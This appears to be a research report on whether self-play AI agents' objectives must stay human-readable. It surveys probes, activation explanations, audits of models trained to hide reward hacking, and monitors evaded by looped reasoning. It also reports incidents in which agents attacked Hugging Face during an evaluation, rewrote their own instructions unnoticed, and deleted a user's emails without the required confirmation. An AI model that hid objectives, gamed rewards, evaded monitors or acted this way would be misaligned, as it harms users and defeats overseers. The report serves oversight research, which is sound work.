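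In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted which it would reach with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the path. The mouse tended to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the route. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes its goal.

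About halfway through the network there are 128 grids, each containing 16 by 16 activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The researchers looked at the grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which the high values followed it. They checked this in two ways:

- They replaced the 11 grids with the corresponding grids from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.
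- They set a single activation to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

These edits worked less well than moving the cheese, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. Subtracting the pattern of activations associated with cheese made the mouse less likely to seek the cheese, but adding more of the pattern had no effect.

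The researchers knew where the cheese had been in training, so they started with two good candidates for the goal. The network's grids also preserved the layout of the maze, so the researchers could see a bright spot move with the cheese. A goal that does not correspond to a place would be harder to find by eye.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether an agent with no built-in model of the game had learned to plan its moves.

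They guessed that a planning agent would represent two facts about every square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They then trained linear probes, which score each value by multiplying activations by learned weights and adding the results. If two activations are 2 and −1, and the weights for "up" are 1.5 and −0.5, the score for "up" is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 3.5. The probe picks the value with the highest score. The actual probes used 32 activations for each square.

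A probe needs labelled examples. Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 games and labelled each square with what the agent later did there. Their probes were far more accurate than probes that received only the board. The readings, drawn as arrows, traced routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

A probe can also find information that the agent doesn't use. To test whether the agent used what the probe found, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

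| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, with random probe | Box's route | Same, with random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent used the plans decoded by the probes. But the researchers had chosen the two concepts in advance, and they already knew the rules of the game and that the agent was trying to get the boxes onto the targets. They discovered how it planned to do this.

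Probes can also predict a language-model agent's actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe on the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Sub-goals in a coding model

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. Each prompt listed two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They searched the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current position, and found 122 whose combined output represented the next subtask.

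Researchers fed the output of these heads into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was in progress. Three tokens before the code for a subtask began, over 90% of the descriptions matched what the model went on to write. When the researchers transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model wrote the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. This suggests that the heads represented the operation rather than the particular words for it.

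However, the model still completed most subtasks when Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped these 122 heads from reading the task and code. Performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads. Someone monitoring just the 122 could therefore miss a sub-goal that reached the output by another route.

The prompt also contained these sub-goals, so the researchers could check each reading against them. But an agent's learned goal may not appear in any prompt.

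### Audits for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had human teams audit a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from that study has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. This can reveal what a model has learned to hide only when it answers as an assistant.

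People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and confession training, for a total of 56.

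The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model writing users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings that the model had to continue | 51.6% |
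| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model helped by writing many varied prompts. Honesty steering did worse than chat alone because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false reports.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from conversations, and they slightly lowered success when the concealment training was stronger.

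Tools made it much easier for the investigator to discover that one model opposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, and in 14 with a model that describes activations in English. Some of the methods that relied only on text from the model being investigated succeeded in 15.

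Finding a clue was also easier than interpreting it. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and every behaviour could be described in a line. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops more diffusely. In ordinary training, an auditor may not know whether a model has any hidden goals, or how many, and nobody knows the correct answer to check the auditor's findings against.

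### Explanations written by a model

Researchers can also ask another model to describe the activations, which avoids having to choose concepts in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. One of these oracles identified the aim and the secret word of a model trained to play Taboo, where a player gives clues to a word without saying it. But an oracle can sometimes answer correctly without reading the other model's aims. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

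Training an oracle in this way also requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no labels for the goals themselves:

1. A verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation and writes a description in English.
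2. A reconstructor, made from the early layers of another copy, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Both train to reduce the error. If the original activation is h and the reconstruction is ĥ, the verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative of the squared distance between them.

For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.5, 0.8), the reward is −0.01. Real activations contain far more numbers, and the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of their variation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate.

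The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. AI auditors with access to the descriptions were also better than auditors without them at finding the cause of misbehaviour in the model from the 2025 auditing game, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

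But the reward only requires the reconstructor to be able to interpret the description, much as the captioning speaker was rewarded when its training partner could interpret its captions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training on written summaries and then applying a KL penalty. Neither measure ensures that the descriptions are true, and some contain false claims about the text the model was processing.

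*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving the wrong account of what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They then steered the model using the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions, and its choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice, but they point out that the activation might represent a belief, an instruction or just a tendency to produce certain outputs, and all of these could respond to the change in the same way.

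More training does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One of the scores that fell measured whether descriptions mentioned the method a model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Having another model reward true claims made the descriptions more accurate when this was done in a short final phase, but vague when it was done throughout training.

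*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools that read a model's activations were no better than the conversation transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Where a change did matter, the English descriptions of the activations explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This is worrying for anyone trying to read an agent's goals, because knowing a goal is useful largely for predicting what the agent will do when circumstances change.

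### Goals with no short description

In these experiments, the researchers could usually state the learned goal in a sentence. An agent that trains on latent goals might learn a goal that no sentence describes well. Suppose a robot arm has learned to favour arrangements of blocks that score highly on a complicated mixture of colours, gaps and angles. In nearly all its training scenes, putting the red block on the left happened to score well.

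A researcher who wanted to train a probe would have to decide what to label:

- The goal vector. Training records contain it, so a probe might recover all 16 numbers from the agent's activations. The researcher would then know which vector the agent was following but not what it meant.
- Whether each state earns a reward. Software can supply these labels by running the success condition. But in CoinRun's training levels, "got the coin" and "reached the end" would have had identical labels, so a probe trained on those levels could not tell the two goals apart.
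- Whether the red block is on the left. The probe might be very accurate, and steering the arm with it might work. The researcher could then conclude that this was the goal, and be wrong about scenes where the mixture favoured something else.
- What the arm does next. This approach worked in Sokoban and does not require a readable goal. It can predict the next few movements, but it does not explain what they are for.

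A written explanation could be wrong in the same way as the third probe. A verbalizer might report that the arm is trying to put the red block on the left. That report would be fluent, and it would be correct in most scenes. Part of the mixture might be in the 20% to 40% of variation that the reconstructions miss, although much of that variation could be irrelevant detail.

The model under study must also already be able to write English, because both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of it. A robot controller cannot write English, and neither can the network that Cowsik and colleagues pretrained without human text. For such systems, researchers would need a separate language model and initial descriptions to train it on, and people would have to be able to write those descriptions.

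### What a partial reading can miss

There are good reasons for optimism. The Sokoban agent learned to represent future box pushes without being trained to, and in a form that a simple probe could read. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work that found human concepts in many different networks. An agent that moves blocks has to keep track of them whatever form its goals take, so even an unreadable goal may affect behaviour through quantities that people understand. Interventions can also show researchers that they are wrong. If the mouse had ignored every edit to the cheese grids, the proposed reading would have failed. A partial reading can be enough to fix a problem, as it was with the faulty language data.

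But a successful intervention shows only that one part of a network affects behaviour. Other parts may affect it too, as in the maze network and the coding model. An engineer who disabled the 11 cheese grids might wrongly conclude that the mouse could no longer seek cheese, when another mechanism could still make it do so. An explanation that leaves out some mechanisms can pass many tests if those mechanisms usually push the agent in the same direction as the ones it includes, but it will fail when they push in different directions.

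Researchers can create such situations deliberately, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall, but they first had to suspect that the agent might be seeking the wall. When the objective is readable, engineers can look for features that always accompany success, such as the end of the level, and separate them from it one at a time. If they can't read the objective, they may have to find the candidates by examining the agent, using methods that have mostly worked when researchers already had a good idea what to look for. The discovery of the faulty language data is the strongest evidence that these methods can reveal an unsuspected cause, but that cause was easy to describe in English once found.

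## What goes wrong when nobody can read the objective

An overseer would have to rely more on probes and written explanations when a self-play system leaves less in readable form. The table compares the main systems described so far.

| System | Form of the task | Form of the success condition | What a person could read | What kept training on course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, 2017 | A state Alice had reached | A short rule comparing two states | The target and the rule | No reward for Alice once Bob was as fast |
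| OpenAI's robot arm | An arrangement of objects | Limits on distance and rotation | The target and the rule | A check for invalid goals, imitation of Alice, and games against older policies |
| Ant with subgoals | Two learned numbers | None for the subgoal, only a reward for the whole task | The reward for the whole task | Earlier practice on Alice's targets |
| DIAYN | A skill number | A trained discriminator | The formula, and each skill after watching it | A shared interest in recognisable skills, and fixed label probabilities |
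| Absolute Zero | A Python puzzle | The interpreter's output | The puzzle and the checking code | A filter that ran each program twice, and varied puzzles |
| R-Zero | A question in English | A majority vote among the solver's answers | The question and the sampled answers | Selection by difficulty, though gains peaked after two rounds |
| G-Zero | A request and a hint in English | A score from the solver's own predictions | The request and the hint | Filters on length, repetition and very large shifts, though gains peaked after two rounds |
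| J-Zero | A request in English | A judge network that keeps training | The request | New training pairs for the judge in each round |
| Theorem proving with a Guide | A theorem in Lean | Lean's check of the proof | The theorem, the proof and the Guide's rubric | Lean, unsolved target problems and the Guide's score |
| Zero-data pretraining | The output of a short program | The next byte of that output | The program, with some effort | A language in which every program runs, a reward for learning progress, and repeated training on old programs |
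| Explorer-Zero | A description in English | A match with saved changes to the environment | The description and the saved states | A proposer that does each task first, and a mechanical gate |

These systems differ in size, subject and training method, so comparing the rows cannot show what readability contributed. But nothing in the last column required a person to read tasks during training. The Stanford team read theorems from a trial run, but only to write the rubric that a model applied. The case for readable objectives therefore rests mostly on what can go wrong while training appears to run smoothly.

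### Reward gaming that looks like progress

Reinforcement learning raises the measured score by any method that works, including methods its designers would reject. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. An engineer who reads "one point per gram of dirt collected" can spot the flaw, because the rule doesn't require the dirt to stay in the bag.

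Suppose a neural network scores how well a robot arm has met a goal given as a vector, and the average score climbs from 0.2 to 0.9. The arm may have become more skilful, or it may have found positions that the network scores too highly. If the network is still training, it may have started giving higher scores for the same performance. The graph of the score would look the same in all these cases. The engineer needs a second measurement to tell them apart, but can't choose one without knowing what the goal was.

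Reward gaming is common with readable objectives, as with the flipped Lego brick and the agreement reward in *Survive or Collapse*, which rose as the solver's accuracy collapsed. In the same experiments, the share of proposals eligible for the training pool rose only at leak rates where training had already collapsed. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this rise to the solver getting worse, but an engineer could have mistaken it for a proposer finding fresh material. The researchers could recognise the failure because the interpreter gave them the true outputs.

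There is less evidence about unreadable success conditions, partly because gaming is hard to prove without an independent standard. Some of J-Zero's gains on open-ended tests may come from gaming, since the models that marked those tests may share its judge's biases. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that systems that use a model to predict what people will find interesting may produce work that is new but uninformative or misleading.

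### Practice of dangerous or useless skills

Because a learnability reward ignores what a task is about, a proposer can earn as much reward for "delete the backup without setting off an alarm" as for "restore the database from its backup". The solver may keep a dangerous skill it learned from a task even if someone later removes that task from the pool.

Systems have practised useless tasks even when people could read those tasks. The Stanford team's proposer filled its theorems with chains of "or", and Alice kept sending the simulated worm in one direction. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) expect the same problem in broad fields such as mathematics or biology, where a system may "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins.

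There is much less evidence of dangerous practice. Explorer-Zero's task of emptying a shopping cart was unwise, but the cart was simulated. Hughes and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading open-ended systems worked in narrow simulations, and argued that the danger grows when a system acts directly on the real world.

A person who read the task "delete the backup without setting off an alarm" could reject it before the solver tried it. If the same goal were a vector, the person could watch the solver pursue it in a simulator, but deleting a backup may look like routine maintenance. In both cases, people can catch a harmful task only if they examine it, and self-play systems produce far more tasks than people can read.

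### How many tasks a reviewer would have to read

Let h be the share of tasks that are harmful, r the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful task on reading it, and n the number of tasks the reviewer reads, chosen at random from a very large pool. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − h × r)^n

If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, the results are as follows.

| Tasks read | Reviewer recognises every harmful task | Reviewer recognises one in ten |
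|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A perfect reviewer who reads 1,000 tasks therefore has about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 tasks, or 300,000 if they recognise only one harmful task in ten. At two minutes each, 30,000 tasks would take one person 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and 300,000 would take about five years. The generator built by Cowsik and colleagues wrote that many programs in fewer than 300 rounds.

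Finding one harmful task doesn't remove the others. At this rate, a pool of a million tasks would contain about 100 harmful ones. A perfect reviewer who read 30,000 of the tasks would find about three harmful ones and leave about 97 in the pool.

Reviewers can find harmful tasks much faster if they know where to look. Suppose a keyword search flags 10,000 of the million tasks, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. One flagged task in 125 is harmful, so a perfect reviewer needs to read only about 370 for a 95% chance of finding one. Reading all 10,000 would take about 330 hours and find all 80, but the other 20 would remain in the pool. This only works if the tasks are in words or code and someone knows which words to search for. If a task is a vector the reviewer cannot interpret, r is zero, so the reviewer has no chance of recognising a harmful goal by reading, however many vectors they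 see.

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but adding more of them may not help much. If ten reviewers each recognise one harmful task in ten, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will recognise a given harmful task. If all ten are copies of one model and overlook the same tasks, the chance stays at 10%.

Investigators faced a similar problem of volume in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) inferred the agents' motive from messages and written reasoning that people could read, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. But there was so much material that the investigators gave much of the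 analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The agents in the incident were working on evaluation tasks that people had given them, not training tasks they had set themselves.

### Objectives that change over many rounds

A success condition that changes a little in every round can end up very different from the one people approved. Suppose each update changes the verdict on a random 1% of outcomes, and no verdict changes back. After 100 updates, the condition matches the original on about 37% of outcomes (0.99^100). A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before would see only a 1% change each time.

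Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something that can lapse in this way. They write the failure as

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t\*) > ε, where t < t′ < t\*

Here A_t′ is something the system produces at time t′, and A_t\* is something it produces later. R_t is the harm an observer would expect from each, given what the observer knew at time t, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. A reviewer might correctly approve the goals of round 100 and still know very little about those of round 1,000.

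Readable text can change gradually too. Chen and colleagues note that when language models hold long conversations with themselves, they drift into patterns that don't depend on the original topic. Sheth and colleagues describe a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a user's email and other accounts. It reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guided its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting changes for two weeks. This account is second-hand, and the agent was rewriting its instructions, not setting itself training tasks. But anyone who opened the file could have compared it with an older copy and deleted the new lines.

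The same comparison can mislead people if the goal is a learned vector. An encoder gives the vector's 16 numbers their meaning, so while the encoder is still training, the same numbers can change from meaning "stack two blocks" to meaning "knock them over." Engineers could score a fixed set of outcomes after every round, but this would detect changes only in those outcomes.

J-Zero's judge changes every round by design. No published self-play experiment appears to have shown an unreadable goal drifting from harmless to harmful, so for now the argument for this danger is based on how the systems work.

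### A harmful goal with a harmless description

Reviewers who can't read a goal might use a translation, such as an image from a decoder or an English description from another model. They would then be approving the translation, but the agent would train on the original goal.

Suppose a proposer produces 10,000 vector goals, of which 100 are harmful. The translator describes 90 of the harmful goals correctly and makes the other ten sound harmless. Reviewers reject the 90, which greatly reduces the immediate danger. But if the proposer is rewarded only for approved goals, training makes goals like the remaining ten more likely. Over many rounds, a growing share of the harmful goals it produces will be ones the translator gets wrong.

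Developers could reduce this pressure by leaving the reviewers' verdicts out of the proposer's reward, but some of it would remain in a system like Absolute Zero, whose proposer sees examples of earlier accepted tasks and may imitate them.

Important conditions can also disappear when the original is in plain English. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw case, in which a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the conversation and dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. No reviewer had approved the condensed text, but a person comparing it with the original could have seen that the instruction was missing. A person cannot check an English description against a vector in this way.

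Researchers have observed parts of this failure separately. Models that describe activations in English sometimes make false claims, and Sheth and colleagues cite work in which language models learned to mislead evaluators with persuasive but incorrect answers. No self-play study appears to report reviewers approving a harmful goal because of a bad translation, but few of these systems have had human reviewers.

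### Repairing an objective without knowing which part is wrong

The short Python condition for stacking blocks rewarded an arm that was holding the red block just above the blue one. An engineer could prevent this by adding a line that requires the gripper to be open, and could tell from the code exactly which outcomes would no longer earn a reward.

If the success condition were a neural network, the engineer would have to collect images of held blocks, label them as failures and retrain the network. The retrained network might reject held blocks but also any scene with the gripper nearby, including finished stacks that the arm had just released. The engineer would have to test for that mistake and for others that are harder to anticipate. Repairing a goal made of 16 learned numbers could also be slow, because a fault may depend on any of the 65,535 combinations of one or more of those numbers.

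It can be even harder to trace a fault to its source. Sheth and colleagues point out that in open-ended systems, small early changes can send later training in a different direction. If an engineer suspected one batch of tasks and repeated the training without it, the proposer would probably write different tasks from then on. The fault might disappear, but the engineer would not know which of the many differences had removed it. Ecoffet and colleagues add that a search may produce entirely new kinds of neural network, and that understanding even a moderately complex one could take an inordinate amount of work. They compare this to neuroscience, which has not yet reverse-engineered the brain.

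A readable objective doesn't guarantee an easy repair. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agent ignored the coin because the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. Still, the researchers could see where the coin was and move it, just as the Stanford team could read the convoluted theorems and tell the Guide to penalise them.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into the causes of such misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, even though people could read much of what those agents wrote. No published case appears to show engineers finding a fault in an unreadable self-set objective and failing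 to repair it. The differences between programs and networks still make it fairly safe to infer that such repairs would be harder.

### Requiring readable objectives

Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting agents train only on objectives people can read. Sigaud and colleagues come close to this with their proposal for teachable agents, whose goals also make sense to their human partners. Sheth and colleagues suggest a "complexity budget", which would limit how complicated a system's products can become, or how much they can change from one to the next, so that reviewers can keep up.

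The best argument for requiring human-readable objectives is that someone who reads a harmful task can remove it before the agent has practised it. Audits and tests of behaviour look for harmful behaviour the agent may already have learned.

The requirement would have to cover the success condition as well as the task, or J-Zero would satisfy it.

The main objection to requiring readable objectives is that people may not have words for some of the most useful goals. A robot might learn faster by aiming for some combination of speed, balance and joint angles that no short sentence describes. Richard Sutton similarly argues that concepts supplied by people will eventually hold an agent back. If this disadvantage is large, developers who accept the requirement could fall behind those who don't. The requirement also leaves the CoinRun problem unsolved, because an agent can learn the wrong goal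 from a readable objective.

### Trusting checks on outcomes

Another approach is to allow objectives in any form and have a trusted program check the results. *Survive or Collapse* gives this approach some support, since a strict gate kept training stable under every reward tested. The paper concludes that researchers should pay more attention to what enters the training pool and less to reward design.

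One check can work for many kinds of objective. OpenAI's program rejected any goal in which an object had fallen off the table, and it could have done the same if Alice's goals had reached Bob as vectors. Sheth and colleagues suggest checking exploration as well, by keeping an agent close to behaviour already known to be safe and limiting what it can do outside a sandbox. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a stricter test: a system must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.

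A check covers only what its designers thought to include. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because the vase was not in its training data and it has not learned that the vase is fragile. A check that measured only the dirt left on the floor would count the run as a success. The gate in *Survive or Collapse* did not check what a program was for, so it would admit a password-cracking exercise as readily as a list-sorting one.

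Checks in a simulator can also miss problems because the real world differs from the simulated one. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to reality.

### Overseers that change with the system

Sheth and colleagues argue that a fixed overseer will become outdated as an agent keeps producing things the overseer has never seen. They suggest overseers that specialise in safety and continue learning alongside the agent. They also propose layers of review, in which monitors that use little compute check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. If the first layer passed on 1% of a million tasks, the next would have 10,000 to examine.

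J-Zero's solver kept improving for longer when the judge trained alongside it, which suggests that a fixed standard can become less useful as a solver improves. The experiment measured performance, not safety, so it offers only indirect evidence about safety.

The main objection is that the overseer becomes another system whose standards people may not be able to read. If it learns from what the agent produces, the overseer and the agent could drift together while still agreeing. The Grounded Proposer Paradox in *Survive or Collapse* suggests that access to the truth does not necessarily prevent this. Sheth and colleagues propose changing overseers as a research direction, not a complete solution, and they keep people in the process because people ultimately define what counts as safe.

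They also claim that open-ended systems face a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and a faster and more accurate monitor could presumably improve safety without slowing the system down. The trade-off is more convincing when people review the tasks, since an agent would have to wait months for someone to read 30,000 of them.

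Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination in a controlled experiment is not evidence of reliable safety and may not last in longer or less restricted runs. They are replying to researchers who hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate and regulate themselves.

### Guided open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind believe that any AI able to surpass people at a wide range of tasks will have to be open-ended. They want people to guide such systems towards discoveries that humanity can understand and benefit from.

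Under their definition, a system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Products are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, some later product will be harder for them to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of them improves the observer's predictions. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, meets both conditions for human players. It kept finding moves that surprised experts, and people who studied its play got better against it. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the noise.

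If people can no longer learn from what a system makes, the system is no longer open-ended for them by this definition. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people need to understand these systems for the systems to be both useful and safe.

Predicting what an agent will do is easier than reading its objective. Someone who had watched a robot arm for thousands of rounds might predict its next arrangement of blocks without understanding the vector that specified it. But the prediction could fail when the arm met a situation unlike those it had trained in.

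Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer ultimately wants, the incentives built into the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents develop. They compare the designer to an economic regulator, who sets the conditions but does not specify the products. They also question whether agents should always follow the search's incentives. Evolution favoured only survival and reproduction, yet much of what people value, including art and justice, came from pursuing other things. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that every departure is bad. But people judge the results of evolution by values that evolution and culture gave them, and agents that departed from the search's incentives might develop values that people would reject.

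Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. However, the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without helping to solve the problem they were brought in for.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their proposal, which is that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. People could steer such a system by choosing which of its products to develop further, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a search that depends on human input can be "intractably expensive". They make few confident recommendations because the problem is complex and researchers have studied it relatively little.

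### Stopping short of full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop before people give up control. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and places four levels below this. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest of the four, a model decides which steps to take and when to stop, but uses only functions that people have written.

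"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of agents for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It finds that risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. To show why human judgement matters, it describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

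Those people could understand what each system was reporting. An overseer who can stop an agent but cannot read its objective has less information for deciding when to do so, and may have to wait until the agent does something visibly wrong.

The definition of full autonomy also does not separate readable systems from unreadable ones. The simulated Ant falls outside it because it wrote no code, even though nobody could read the subgoals it followed. Absolute Zero writes and runs programs that any programmer can inspect, yet it would count as fully autonomous if its filter and list of forbidden modules are not strict enough to count as limits.

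Opponents of a ban say it would give up large benefits. Some hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and some think it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system, and they call for reliable ways to override agents. They do not say how much people must understand for their control to be meaningful. For example, a developer could make an agent pause for approval after every thousand tasks it sets itself, but the person giving approval might see only a list of vectors they cannot read.

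## Research that would settle whether objectives must stay readable

Nobody appears to have compared self-play systems that differ only in how readable their objectives are. Five experiments could supply much of the missing evidence. Their designs, sample sizes and thresholds are this report's proposals unless a source is named. All five can use a simulated table of blocks and cups, because software can record every outcome there and calculate which ones earn a reward.

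### The same task in four forms

In the first experiment, the proposer moves some objects and the software saves the final arrangement. The proposer then sends the solver a message about it. The solver starts from the original layout, sees only the message, and earns a reward if every object ends up within 4 centimetres of its saved position, the tolerance in OpenAI's robot-arm work. The message takes one of four forms:

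- an English sentence
- a short program that tests positions
- a vector of 16 numbers
- an English sentence in which software has replaced each word with a code word, always the same one

Each form gets ten runs, with the same starting model, computing budget and verifier. The messages also need the same capacity, or vectors might do better just by giving positions more precisely. Sixteen numbers, each with 256 possible values, carry 128 bits in total, and 13 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 carry at most about 130.

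The coded sentences separate the effect of readability from other differences between words and numbers. If vectors outperform both coded and plain sentences, the advantage comes from what vectors can express. If coded sentences do worse than plain ones, the solver is benefiting from the English it learned in pretraining.

Researchers would measure the agents' ability on arrangements that people designed and kept out of training. To count undetected faults, they would list unwanted outcomes in advance, such as a cup lying on its side, and use software to find the tasks that require them. Reviewers would then read each task's message for one minute and accept or reject the task. Researchers would compare forms of objective by the share of unwanted tasks that reviewers accept, holding the rate of wrongly rejected good tasks equal. With 200 unwanted tasks per form, a difference of less than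 about ten percentage points could be chance.

The case for readable objectives would be strong if reviewers missed 30% of unwanted tasks expressed as sentences and 80% of those expressed as vectors, while the solvers scored within two points of each other. It would be weak if reviewers missed about the same share in every form, since reading would then add no protection. If reading helped but solvers given sentences scored much lower, developers would have to decide whether the protection justified the loss in ability.

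The closest existing work is about monitoring a model's reasoning rather than its tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, called for research on which model designs make reasoning harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets them compute more without writing more. The researchers gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model the answers to some questions and told it to hide that it had them. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether it revealed the use of the answer. When the researchers increased the number of passes from four to eight, the monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five kinds of task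 showed weaker or different trends.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. But the models also differed in training data and methods, which could have hidden an effect, so it would be better to start all the block-moving agents from the same model.

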